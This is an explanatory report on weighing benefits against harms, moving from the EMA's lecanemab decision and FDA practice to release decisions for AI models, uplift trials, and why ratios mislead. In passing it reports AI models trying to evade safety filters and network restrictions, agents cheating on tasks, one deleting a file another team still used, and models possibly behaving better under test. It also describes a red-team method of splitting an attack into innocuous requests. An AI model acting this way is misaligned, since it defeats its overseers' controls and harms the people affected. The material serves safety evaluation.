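Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its most worrying side effect is ARIA, swelling or bleeding in the brain that is visible on a scan. Most patients with ARIA have no symptoms, but a few cases are fatal.

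The EMA's committee on human medicines refused lecanemab in July 2024. The main trial rated patients on a dementia scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores mean greater impairment. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66. The committee decided that this small difference did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects (EMA, 2024).

The company asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding the patients at highest risk, who have two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4. Brain swelling occurred in 32.6% of these patients on lecanemab, compared with 10.9% of patients with one copy and 5.4% of patients with none. The drug also didn't seem to work in patients with two copies, for unknown reasons. The EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) contains an effects table for the remaining 1,521 patients, simplified here.

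| Effect over 18 months | Lecanemab | Placebo | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening on the dementia scale | 1.22 points | 1.76 points | Difference probably between 0.29 and 0.78 |
| Worsening on a test of memory and thinking | 4.39 points | 5.90 points | Difference probably between 0.54 and 2.49 |
| Decline on a scale of daily activities | 3.87 points | 5.81 points | Difference probably between 1.03 and 2.84 |
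| Brain swelling with symptoms | 1.6% | 0% | None noted |
| Small or surface brain bleeds | 12.9% | 6.8% | Can occur at any time during treatment |
| Brain bleeds larger than 1 cm | 0.5% (4 of 757) | 0.3% (2 of 764) | Unclear how risky the drug is for patients on blood thinners |
| Seizures linked to ARIA | 0.1% (1 of 757) | 0.1% (1 of 764) | None noted |

The assessors also noted that the company chose this group of patients after seeing the results (a post hoc analysis). That makes the benefit figures less trustworthy than the ranges suggest.

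The placebo column is needed to work out how much risk lecanemab adds. Alzheimer's disease itself weakens blood vessels in the brain, so about half of the smaller bleeds would have happened without the drug. Of the 13 cases per 100 patients on lecanemab (the absolute risk), the drug adds about 6 (the marginal risk).

In November 2024 the committee approved lecanemab for patients with one copy of ApoE4 or none. The benefit in this group was only slightly larger than in the whole trial, at 0.54 points instead of 0.45. The difference in risk was larger, with swelling with symptoms in 1.6% of patients instead of 2.8%. The committee also barred patients on anticoagulants from taking the drug, and required doctors to register every patient before the first infusion and the company to run a study of all patients treated in the EU. A single score for lecanemab would not have distinguished the option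 the committee had refused from the one it approved.

The table doesn't show how to weigh half a point on a dementia scale against a brain bleed, so the committee had to judge that. It considered an estimate that patients on the drug reached a given level of decline about six months later than those on placebo. Although all the members had the same figures, several recorded their disagreement with the majority.

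The table also has no row for deaths. In the trial, 6 of 898 patients on lecanemab and 7 of 897 on placebo died, which is no real difference. But by then, four patients treated in ordinary medical practice had been reported to have died with brain swelling or bleeding. The committee discussed these reports in the text and noted how little information it had about them. A formula that used only the numbers in the table would have left out these reports. The EMA has kept reviewing such reports, and in February 2026 it published *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms* for lecanemab's approval.

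The published table also lacks the best and worst values that the 2012 method called for. Anyone who wanted to turn the table into a weighted score would have to supply them.

### Why the FDA refused a formula

By 2019, a core group of large drug companies had been pressing the FDA for over a decade to adopt a quantitative formula, according to the Pink Sheet's *Benefit-Risk Math*. The agency explained its refusal in its *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013). A formula needs numerical weights, and the agency thought the judgments behind them were "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". It worried that a complicated model would hide these judgments from anyone trying to understand a decision. It also thought formulas were best suited to yes-or-no questions, whereas many of its approvals come with conditions.

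The FDA wanted reviewers to describe each benefit and risk as quantitatively as possible, and then explain in words how they had weighed them.

Participants at the 2017 workshop raised more practical problems. Some of the FDA's large quantitative assessments had taken up to a year, at least as long as an entire drug review. Participants guessed that such methods would be useful in fewer than 10% of cases, those where the evidence was especially uncertain or reviewers disagreed. Some were uneasy about having to calculate a final number that would indicate whether to approve a drug. But they also saw advantages. If a reviewer says they are "mostly certain" that a drug is safe, one colleague may take that to mean 90% and another 70%, and they won't notice the difference until someone asks for a number.

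In its 2021 draft guidance, the FDA said that benefit-risk assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE), whose members study the effects of drugs in large populations, objected. ISPE (2021) asked whose judgment the FDA meant and why it had to be qualitative, noting that the agency had recently used structured quantitative methods itself. It proposed replacing "inevitably" with "often".

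The final guidance, two years later, kept "inevitably" and added that the judgment was "by the Agency". The addition didn't explain why the judgment had to be qualitative. The FDA accepts quantitative analyses from companies, including ones that combine benefits and risks. These can inform its decision but don't determine it. In 2026 Eggers still described the framework as fundamentally qualitative, with room for numerical weighing where feasible and useful.

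Anyone who approves a drug has decided that its benefits are worth its harms, so they have weighted one against the other, even if they never wrote the weights down. This weakens the FDA's complaint about arbitrary weights, and writing the weights down at least lets people debate them. The complaint about yes-or-no questions doesn't apply to a formula that compares several options, including restricted approval, as the EMA's third step allows.

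Adding weights to existing estimates of a drug's effects is fairly quick. The EMA reported that when it tried out weighted models on five drugs, each team of assessors finished in less than a working day. That time did not include the scientific assessment, a separate exercise in which estimating the effects can take months.

A stronger objection is that a single number can hide the reasoning behind it. A busy official can read a page of reasons and spot a bad one, but may not notice one bad weight among twenty. The EMA's team proposed charts showing how far each weight would have to change before a different option scored highest, which help if someone looks at them.

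The two sides were closer than the argument over "inevitably" suggests. Mezher (2017), in *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Assessment*, quotes Richard Forshee, an FDA official, as saying nobody believed quantitative methods would replace judgment in very difficult decisions. Both sides wanted good estimates of each effect, and they mainly disagreed about whether regulators should also have to put numbers on their values.

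### From a drug to a general-purpose model

A regulator independent of the drug's maker approves a drug for a stated use in a defined population, after controlled trials. The release of a general-purpose AI model usually meets none of these conditions. One person may use the model to fill in a tax return and another to write malware. The developer often doesn't know who the users will be, has no trial comparing people with and without the model, and decides for itself whether to release it.

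In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the government could approve advanced AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and can block its release based on the results. Each power strengthens the other, because companies follow the testing rules when they need approval.

The system works for drugs partly because a drug is easy to identify. It is a particular molecule from a known company, and clinical trials are hard to run in secret. Regulators also know most of what can go wrong. For example, they have been measuring liver damage for a long time and have a good idea of what it leads to.

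AI models are much harder to assess than drugs. Another company can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools, which may make it a different product with different risks. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during tests than in real use. Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model could still cause harm, because a thief could copy it and use it.

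Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles. The first is enforcing the tests and restrictions. The second, perhaps more important, is that drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, whereas nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. They don't rule out approval, however. The US government began regulating drugs in 1906 without the power to block most of them, introduced review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. AI regulators could also learn as they go, although Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this is a poor plan if the worst harms come early.

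These are objections to a legal system of approval. A developer could set out benefits and risks the way regulators do without such a system, but would have to adapt parts of the method.

The most awkward problem for a full release is that it has no stated use. The top row of the FDA's table describes the one condition a drug treats, but a chatbot would need an entry for each major use, and those entries would still leave out uses nobody foresaw. A restricted release is much closer to a drug approval. For example, the partners who received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own software, which is about as specific as the use on a drug label.

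Defining the population is harder. The EMA could make lecanemab safer because the drug would harm the patients who take it, and a genetic test identifies those at highest risk. There is no such test for criminal intent, and people can lie on an application form. The FDA's risk row can include harm to others, which the agency considers for vaccines and for drugs that people may misuse, such as opioids. For AI models, harm to others would often be the main entry in that row.

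The comparison with a placebo carries over well to AI models. A developer can give some volunteers the new model and others only the tools they already have, then compare how well each group does. Such a trial can measure everyday benefits, such as time saved, and some kinds of uplift, but not how often a model would contribute to a catastrophe, because no trial of that could be large enough or ethical.

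The row on current treatments in the FDA's framework also applies to AI models, but existing alternatives can have the opposite effect. When patients already have good, safe drugs, regulators are less willing to accept a risky new one. An AI developer that considers only marginal risk may treat rivals' dangerous models as a reason to release its own.

A regulator's independence is the hardest part to replace. FDA reviewers rerun a company's analyses, and members of the EMA's committee can publish their disagreement. A developer filling in its own table can leave out an embarrassing row, and outsiders may not have the data to notice. Separating facts from judgments would still help, because critics could see which figures the company relied on. Follow-up is a problem even under a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years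 later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further studies. A developer that sets its own follow-up studies is under less pressure to finish them.

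## Drawing up the table of benefits and harms for a model

An AI developer can adapt the effects table that drug regulators use by replacing the drug and the placebo with release options. The table below is for a hypothetical company deciding what to do with a new general-purpose model it has trained. The figures and evidence ratings are all invented.

| Criterion (all figures invented) | Hold | Restricted release | Full release | Quality of evidence |
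|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: everyday tasks completed correctly | 60% | 72% | 75% | Good: trial with customers |
| Over-refusal: legitimate requests refused | 3% | 6% | 2% | Good: sample of real requests |
| Harmful answers per million conversations | 40 | 50 | 120 | Fair: tests plus assumptions about users |
| Added yearly chance of contributing to an event that kills a million people | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Poor: expert judgment |

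Full release does best on the first two rows and worst on the other two, so the company can't decide from the table alone. Most of the work of drawing up the table is deciding what each number refers to. The company names the options, chooses a comparison, lists the criteria, removes double counting, sets the units and time span, and records how good the evidence is, in that order.

### Options and comparison

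An option in the table is a model together with its safeguards and its users. In July 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in two set-ups: the bare model that other companies build into their software, and the claude.ai app, where standing instructions tell the model how to handle sensitive topics. The bare model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of requests for harmful help, and the app to 98.54%. The bare model refused 0.09% of sensitive but legitimate requests, and the app refused 0.47%. The bare model therefore gave harmful answers about two and a half times as often, while the app refused legitimate requests about five times as often. The instructions may not explain the whole difference, because the app's model always reasons before it answers, while the bare model was tested both with and without reasoning. Whatever the cause, the results differ enough that each set-up needs its own column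 in the table.

The invented company therefore writes out its options in full. Under restricted release, the new model has strict filters on biology and computer security, can't browse the web unattended, and is available only to customers whose identity and business the company has checked. Under full release, it has lighter filters.

Next the company chooses what to compare the options with, and this choice alone can change the size of a harm in the table. With full release, the new model gives 120 harmful answers per million conversations. That is 120 more than with no model at all and 80 more than with the current model. If a rival already sells a model that gives 110 (also an invented figure), it is 10 more than with the rival's model.

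The right comparison depends on what would happen otherwise. If this company holds the new model back, its customers keep using the current one, so the current model is the natural baseline. Comparing with the rival assumes that everyone who would get a harmful answer from the new model would otherwise go to the rival, which is probably true of some of them. Comparing with no model gives the absolute risk, which matters if the company is deciding whether to offer such a service at all.

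Benefits and harms have to be measured against the same baseline, as with marginal benefit and marginal risk. Suppose the rival's model completes 74% of everyday tasks (another invented figure). Full release then improves task success by 1 point over the rival's model, but by 15 points over the company's own current model. A company that measured benefit against its own model and harm against the rival's could report 15 points of benefit for only 10 harmful answers.

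The company uses its current model as the baseline. The first three rows give the level under each option, so a reader can subtract one from the other. The last row gives only the added chance, because nobody at the company could estimate the total chance. The zero under "hold" is true by definition and doesn't mean the current model is harmless.

### Listing each effect once

To list the criteria, the company has to think about who will use the model and for what, including misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so the company groups them and keeps only the effects that could change its choice. It leaves out electricity use, for example, because it would be about the same for all three options.

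Evidence from *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) supports dividing harm into narrower rows instead of using one row called "harm". Three doctoral students with expertise in the relevant fields rated AI answers to 173 hazardous science questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. They scored executability, which is how far someone could carry out the instructions, net-new risk, which is how much the answer adds to public sources, and overall harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.81 on executability and 0.77 on net-new risk, but only 0.57 on overall harm. Li and colleagues think each expert weighed executability and net-new risk differently when scoring overall harm, without saying so.

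They then combine the parts with a fixed formula:

$$S = V \times R \times \frac{E + N}{8}$$

Here *V* is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. *E* and *N* are executability and net-new risk, each from 1 to 4. Agreement on this combined score was 0.83, higher than on its parts. But the formula trades executability against net-new risk. For the same hazard, an answer that repeats a complete public recipe (*E* = 4, *N* = 1) scores the same as one that contains something new but unusable (*E* = 1, *N* = 4). Someone worried about amateurs might fear the first answer more, and someone worried about experts might fear the second. The effects table should keep such parts separate so that people can see any trade-off between them.

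Ready-made scores also cause double counting. The HELM safety score from Kaiyom and colleagues includes XSTest, a test set that checks for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A developer that entered the HELM score as a harm and gave needless refusals their own row would count some of them twice.

The invented company found two overlaps in its first draft. Refused tasks counted as both refusals and failures, so the company now measures task success only on tasks the model attempts. The remaining gap between 72% and 75% exists because the restricted version can't browse the web. Help with a weapon of mass destruction would have counted both as a harmful answer and towards the chance of catastrophe, so the company removed such answers from the third row. It also avoided adding a row for every test, because a virology exam, a laboratory trial and a panel of experts can all be evidence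 for the same row.

### From test scores to yearly totals

Test results are rarely in the unit needed for a deployment decision. The bare version of Opus 5 gave harmful answers to 3.66% of Anthropic's harmful test requests, but most real conversations contain no such request. To get the rate of harmful answers per conversation, a developer has to multiply the share of conversations that contain a harmful request by the share of those requests that the model answers harmfully.

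Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request. The bare version would then give about 37 harmful answers per million conversations and the app about 15. If the share were one in 100, the figures would be 366 and 146. The mix of users therefore matters as much as the model, and it changes with who has access. The real rate may be lower because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra monitoring it uses in production, which should catch some harmful exchanges, but it may be higher because a determined user can rephrase a refused request and try again.

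A harmful answer doesn't always lead to an injury. Opus 5 scored slightly below other recent Claude models, mainly because it sometimes gave too much detail about illegal drugs and disordered eating. Some people who read such an answer will hurt themselves, but others will do nothing with it. The company counts harmful answers because it can observe them, and it should note in the table that they are a proxy for injuries, which it can't observe.

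Over-refusal rates depend just as heavily on which requests are tested. Anthropic's legitimate test requests cover 16 sensitive policy areas in seven languages. Li and colleagues built 600 harder ones by taking hazardous questions and changing their purpose to detection, defence or emergency response while keeping the alarming words. Such tests overstate how often a model refuses everyday requests, so the company filled in the second row from a sample of its own customers' legitimate requests.

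Rates also leave out scale. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. At that rate, a billion outputs could include up to 100,000 such cases.

The invented company expects 100 million conversations a year under every option, because nearly all its customers are businesses that would pass its checks. There would then be 4,000 harmful answers a year under hold, 5,000 under restricted release and 12,000 under full release. Because the number of conversations is the same for every option, the options rank in the same order by rate as by total.

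They can diverge when access differs. Suppose only 10 million conversations moved to the new model under restricted release, and the other 90 million stayed on the current one. The total would be 4,100 harmful answers, barely more than under hold. But if each conversation contains one task, restricted release would add only 1.2 million completed tasks a year instead of 12 million, compared with 15 million for full release. Restricted release would then do less than a tenth as much good as full release, even though their success rates of 72% and 75% are almost equal.

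The time span matters most for the last row. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 2,000 over five years. One year is a reasonable period for a model that the company runs on its own computers and will soon replace, but it is too short for one that people can download, because the company couldn't take it back.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial is the AI counterpart of a drug trial with a placebo group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet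 and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the models gave no uplift. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

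The partial results suggest some uplift. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, the team also designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. An effects table should include ranges like this one, because "no significant effect" alone would look like zero effect.

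The trial's results surprised experts and forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of participants would finish with the internet and 27% with AI. A developer relying on that forecast would have entered 15 percentage points of uplift in the table.

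The same trial measured success at real work, which belongs in the first row of the table. One task was growing human cells without contaminating them, a routine skill in medical research. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Without a control group, a developer might have credited the models with the full 68.8% instead of the 13.5-point difference.

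Tests on a computer produced very different results for models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

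Part of the gap arises because laboratory work takes manual and visual skills that come with practice. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a beginner can't easily spot. But the trial may have understated what the models could do. METR (2026) points out that many people may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo to ask what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often outscored novices using them, so those novices weren't making full use of the models either. As people become better at using AI, laboratory results may move closer to test scores.

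Neither study can supply the last row of the invented table. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the steps. A developer would also have to estimate how many people want to cause such an event, how many of them would use its model, and how often they would succeed only because of the model.

### Recording the quality of evidence

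For each row, the company records which version of the model it tested, on whom, how widely the results varied, and how far its measure is from the outcome it cares about. The version matters because good evidence goes out of date quickly. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The models tested are now several generations old. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide, but only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

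Averages can hide disagreement. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked outside specialists to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights few experts could provide). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a rating none of them gave. Listing all three ratings lets readers see the disagreement and ask what the third expert did differently.

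The grader can also distort a result, because a model looks safer than it is if the grader skips its worst answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues tested AI models as graders of harmful answers, GPT-4o graded all of one especially harmful set, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of it, mostly because it refused to judge the rest.

### The shared-skill problem

The rows of the table aren't independent, because one skill can produce both benefit and harm, as with Mythos Preview's hacking ability. One of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 could serve as evidence for either. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. The graders couldn't reliably tell the general microbiologists' plans from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without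 the model. An agriculture ministry would welcome this result, but Anthropic ran the exercise as part of its assessment of biological weapons risk, because a model that can stand in for a rare specialist on a farm problem might do the same for someone building a weapon.

Developers try to separate the good uses of a skill from the bad ones. Fable 5.1, the version of the same model that Anthropic offers to everyone, will look for security flaws in source code, the readable form of a program that programmers write. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Some defenders have only the compiled program, so they can't use Fable 5.1 to search it for flaws.

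Attackers can also use only requests that the model is allowed to answer. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, the testers broke the job into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as writing a fix or explaining a type of flaw, and never told the model their purpose. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, though a weaker model had to supply the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. An over-refusal test would still count those requests as legitimate, so a filter strict enough to block them would reduce harm but increase over-refusal. Anthropic saw this pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in security-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

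Benefit and harm don't always rise together. On a set of open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 achieved the most serious kind of attack on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. A defender repairing software mostly needs to find the flaws, so Opus 5, the less dangerous model, could help them nearly as much.

The invented company has to keep these links in mind when it asks what would happen if its estimates were wrong. Suppose the new model is better at biology than the tests suggested. Its customers in medical research would complete more tasks, and the chance of a catastrophe would probably go up too. If the company raised its estimate of completed tasks but not its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, it would be describing a model it is unlikely to have. It would do better to draw up a second table for a stronger model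 and a third for a weaker one, and estimate every row again in each.

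## Dividing benefit by harm, and why subtraction works better

Subtracting harm from benefit works better than dividing benefit by harm for choosing among release options, although it requires an exchange rate between the two. Division is the most obvious way to turn an effects table into one number, and doctors use similar ratios to explain treatments to patients, where they have some advantages. But an almost useless model can have the highest ratio if it does very little harm.

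### Ratios at the bedside

Medicine's ratios start from two differences between treated patients and a comparison group. The absolute risk reduction (ARR) is how much less often treated patients suffer the outcome that the treatment should prevent. The absolute risk increase (ARI) is how much more often they suffer a side effect. Turning each upside down gives the number needed to treat (NNT) and the number needed to harm (NNH):

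$$\text{NNT} = \frac{1}{\text{ARR}}, \qquad \text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{ARI}}$$

If a drug cuts the risk of relapse from 20% to 15%, the ARR is 0.05, and doctors have to treat 20 patients to prevent one relapse. A good drug has a low NNT and a high NNH.

Buonaiuto, Mangiacotti and colleagues (2026), in *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer*, calculated both numbers for ten trials. One trial compared the drug T-DM1 with an older drug, trastuzumab, in 1,486 patients. At five years the NNT was 8, so for every eight patients on T-DM1 instead of trastuzumab, one more was alive and free of invasive cancer. Severe side effects occurred in 25.7% of patients on T-DM1 and 15.4% of those on trastuzumab, for an NNH of 10.

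Dividing one number by the other gives the "likelihood of being helped or harmed" (LHH):

$$\text{LHH} = \frac{\text{NNH}}{\text{NNT}} = \frac{\text{ARR}}{\text{ARI}}$$

For T-DM1 this ratio is 10/8, or 1.25, so the drug is slightly more likely to help a patient than to cause a severe side effect. Lu, Liu and colleagues planned to use the same measure for shingles pain drugs in *Should we prescribe anticonvulsants for acute herpes zoster neuralgia*.

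The LHH depends heavily on which benefit and harm it compares. For T-DM1, the NNH for stopping treatment because of side effects is 6, which lowers the LHH to 0.75. If the benefit is survival at five years, the NNT is 27, and the LHH for severe side effects is only 0.37. The measure also counts a return of cancer and a low platelet count equally. A patient who thinks the cancer's return would be five times as bad as a severe side effect can multiply the LHH of 1.25 by five and get 6.25, but this already requires an exchange rate between the two outcomes.

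There is a good case for using these numbers when a doctor and patient are choosing a treatment. Buonaiuto and colleagues think patients may understand "one in 12 patients treated will benefit over five years" better than a risk reduction of 7 to 8%. The choice is also narrow, usually between one drug and one alternative, and the same person gets the benefit and the side effects. The doctor and patient can look at the NNT and NNH separately and judge whether the benefit or the harm is large enough to matter.

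But *Ten Commandments for patient-centred treatment* warns that most patients find both numbers hard to understand, and that people differ widely in how they weigh a given benefit against a given harm. Researchers also make mistakes with them. Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, describes a trial in very elderly people with high blood pressure which reported that 94 people needed to be treated for two years to prevent one stroke. The researchers hadn't allowed for patients' different lengths of follow-up, and the correct number was 63.

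### Why the least useful model wins

The invented company from the previous section could divide task success by harmful answers for each release option. The last row of this table adds another invented model, which completes hardly any tasks.

| Option | Tasks completed (%) | Harmful answers per million conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Restricted release | 72 | 50 | 1.44 |
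| Full release | 75 | 120 | 0.625 |
| Nearly useless model | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The nearly useless model has by far the highest ratio. The company could exclude it by requiring at least 50% task success, but hold would then score slightly higher than restricted release. Restricted release adds 12 points of task success for 10 more harmful answers per million, or 1.2 points each. This lowers the overall ratio because the current model already gets 1.5 points per harmful answer. The company might think the extra task success is well worth the added harm, but it couldn't choose restricted release if it had to pick the option with the highest ratio.

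The same rule would limit a model to its few safest uses. A model that only corrected spelling would do almost no harm, so nearly any additional use would lower its ratio. Inverting the ratio to harmful answers per completed task gives the same ranking. A model that refuses everything would then score zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Ratios make sense when a developer has a fixed allowance of harm to divide among many small products. If it could accept only 5,000 harmful answers a year across all its products, it would get the most benefit by starting with the products that offer the most benefit per harmful answer. Release options for one model are different because the developer can choose only one.

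Calculating the ratio from the differences between options, as doctors do with the LHH, removes the nearly useless model's advantage but still leaves out scale. If every conversation moves to the new model under restricted release, the company's customers complete 12 million more tasks a year and receive 1,000 more harmful answers. If only a tenth of the conversations move, both figures are a tenth as large, but the ratio remains 12,000 extra tasks per extra harmful answer. Full release adds 15 million tasks and 8,000 harmful answers, a ratio of only 1,875, so it ranks below a restricted release that hardly anyone uses.

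### Small differences near zero

The ratio is most sensitive when harm is rare. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

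The 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. To see how a ratio would score them, suppose each of the six models below completes 80% of its tasks (an invented figure).

| Model | Runs with cheating | 80 divided by cheating rate | 80 minus cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 100 | 79.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 73 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 20 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10 | 72.0 |
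| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1.6 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.3 | 17.2 |

Choosing Astra over Sol prevents 3 cases of cheating in every 1,000 runs and raises the ratio by 27, while choosing Grok 4.7 over Gemini 3.8 Flash prevents 119 and raises it by only 0.3. Astra would tie with Sol even if it completed only 58% of its tasks, so using the ratio could mean giving up 22 points of usefulness to avoid 0.3 points of cheating. Subtraction, here with an exchange rate of 1, gives each prevented case the same value regardless of how often the models cheat.

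Measurement error makes the problem with division worse. Faisal gives a confidence interval, or range of plausible values, of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% measured for Claude Opus 5.5. Across that range, the ratio falls from 67 to 10, while the difference falls only from 78.8 to 72.2.

### Recounting a cost, and losing the signs

A ratio also depends on whether over-refusal counts as a harm or as a loss of benefit. Compared with hold, over-refusal in the invented table is 3 points higher under restricted release and 1 point lower under full release. Suppose a point of over-refusal is as bad as losing a point of task success, and each extra harmful answer per million is as bad as losing 0.05 points. The extra harmful answers are then equivalent to losing 0.5 points under restricted release and 4 points under full release.

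| Compared with hold | Restricted release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, with refusals as lost benefit | (12 − 3) / 0.5 = 18 | (15 + 1) / 4 = 4 |
| Ratio, with refusals as harm | 12 / (0.5 + 3) = 3.4 | 15 / (4 − 1) = 5 |
| Benefit minus harm, either way | 8.5 | 12 |

Restricted release has the higher ratio in the first row and full release in the second, although nothing about the model has changed. A manager who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing whether to subtract over-refusal from the benefit or add it to the harm. That choice doesn't change the result when harm is subtracted from benefit, because taking 3 points off the benefit lowers the score by the same amount as adding 3 points to the harm.

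Dividing one difference by another also hides their signs. Going from hold to restricted release gains 12 points of task success and adds 10 harmful answers per million, so the ratio is 12/10 = 1.2. Going back loses 12 points and avoids 10 harmful answers per million, so the ratio is −12/−10, which is also 1.2. A high ratio is good in the first case, where it means a lot of benefit gained per added harm, and bad in the second, where it means a lot of benefit lost per harm avoided.

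Negative ratios are no clearer. A model with 5 more points of task success and 10 fewer harmful answers scores −0.5, and so does a model with 5 fewer points and 10 more harmful answers, even though developers would want only the first.

### Why a ratio's confidence interval can be infinite

When the difference in harm might be zero, the ratio has no sensible upper limit. The statistician Edgar Fieller developed the standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Let *b* and *h* be the estimated differences in benefit and harm between two options, and let *s*<sub>b</sub> and *s*<sub>h</sub> be their standard errors, which measure how far each estimate is likely to be from the truth. If the two errors are independent, Fieller's 95% interval contains every ratio *R* for which

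$$(b - Rh)^2 \le 1.96^2\,(s_b^2 + R^2 s_h^2).$$

The left side measures how far *b* − *Rh* is from zero, and the right side measures how far it could be from zero by chance. The interval therefore includes a value of *R* if the data are compatible with the true benefit being equal to *R* times the true harm.

For very large *R*, the terms with *R*² dominate, and the condition becomes *h*² ≤ 1.96² *s*<sub>h</sub>², which holds whenever the difference in harm isn't statistically significant. The interval then includes every sufficiently large ratio, so it has no upper end.

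Suppose the invented company's estimate of 12 extra points of task success has a standard error of 2, and its estimate of 10 extra harmful answers has a standard error of 6. The true difference in harm could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 22. Fieller's method then gives an interval in two pieces, consisting of all ratios above about 0.5 and all ratios below about −6.8. The negative piece appears because restricted release may cause slightly fewer harmful answers than hold. As the possible difference in harm shrinks to zero, the ratio grows without limit. Just below zero, the ratio is a very large negative number, and it moves back toward zero as the difference becomes more negative.

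Doctors have the same problem with the number needed to treat (NNT), which is 1 divided by an uncertain difference. If a drug's risk reduction is 10 percentage points but could be anywhere from −5 to 25, the NNT is 10. Its interval runs from one extra patient harmed for every 20 treated, through infinity, to one extra patient helped for every 4. The statistician Douglas Altman recommended writing such intervals this way in 1998, and Buonaiuto and colleagues adopted his method.

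In the breast cancer trials, treating 100 patients with abemaciclib was estimated to save one life over five years. The confidence interval for this NNT ran from one additional death per 193 patients, through infinity (no effect), to one life saved per 39. Someone who saw only the number 100 might think the trial had shown a small benefit, when the drug might have had no effect on survival. *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes* found that only a third of the articles it reviewed gave a confidence interval for the NNT, so many readers see only the estimate.

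### Subtracting with a stated exchange rate

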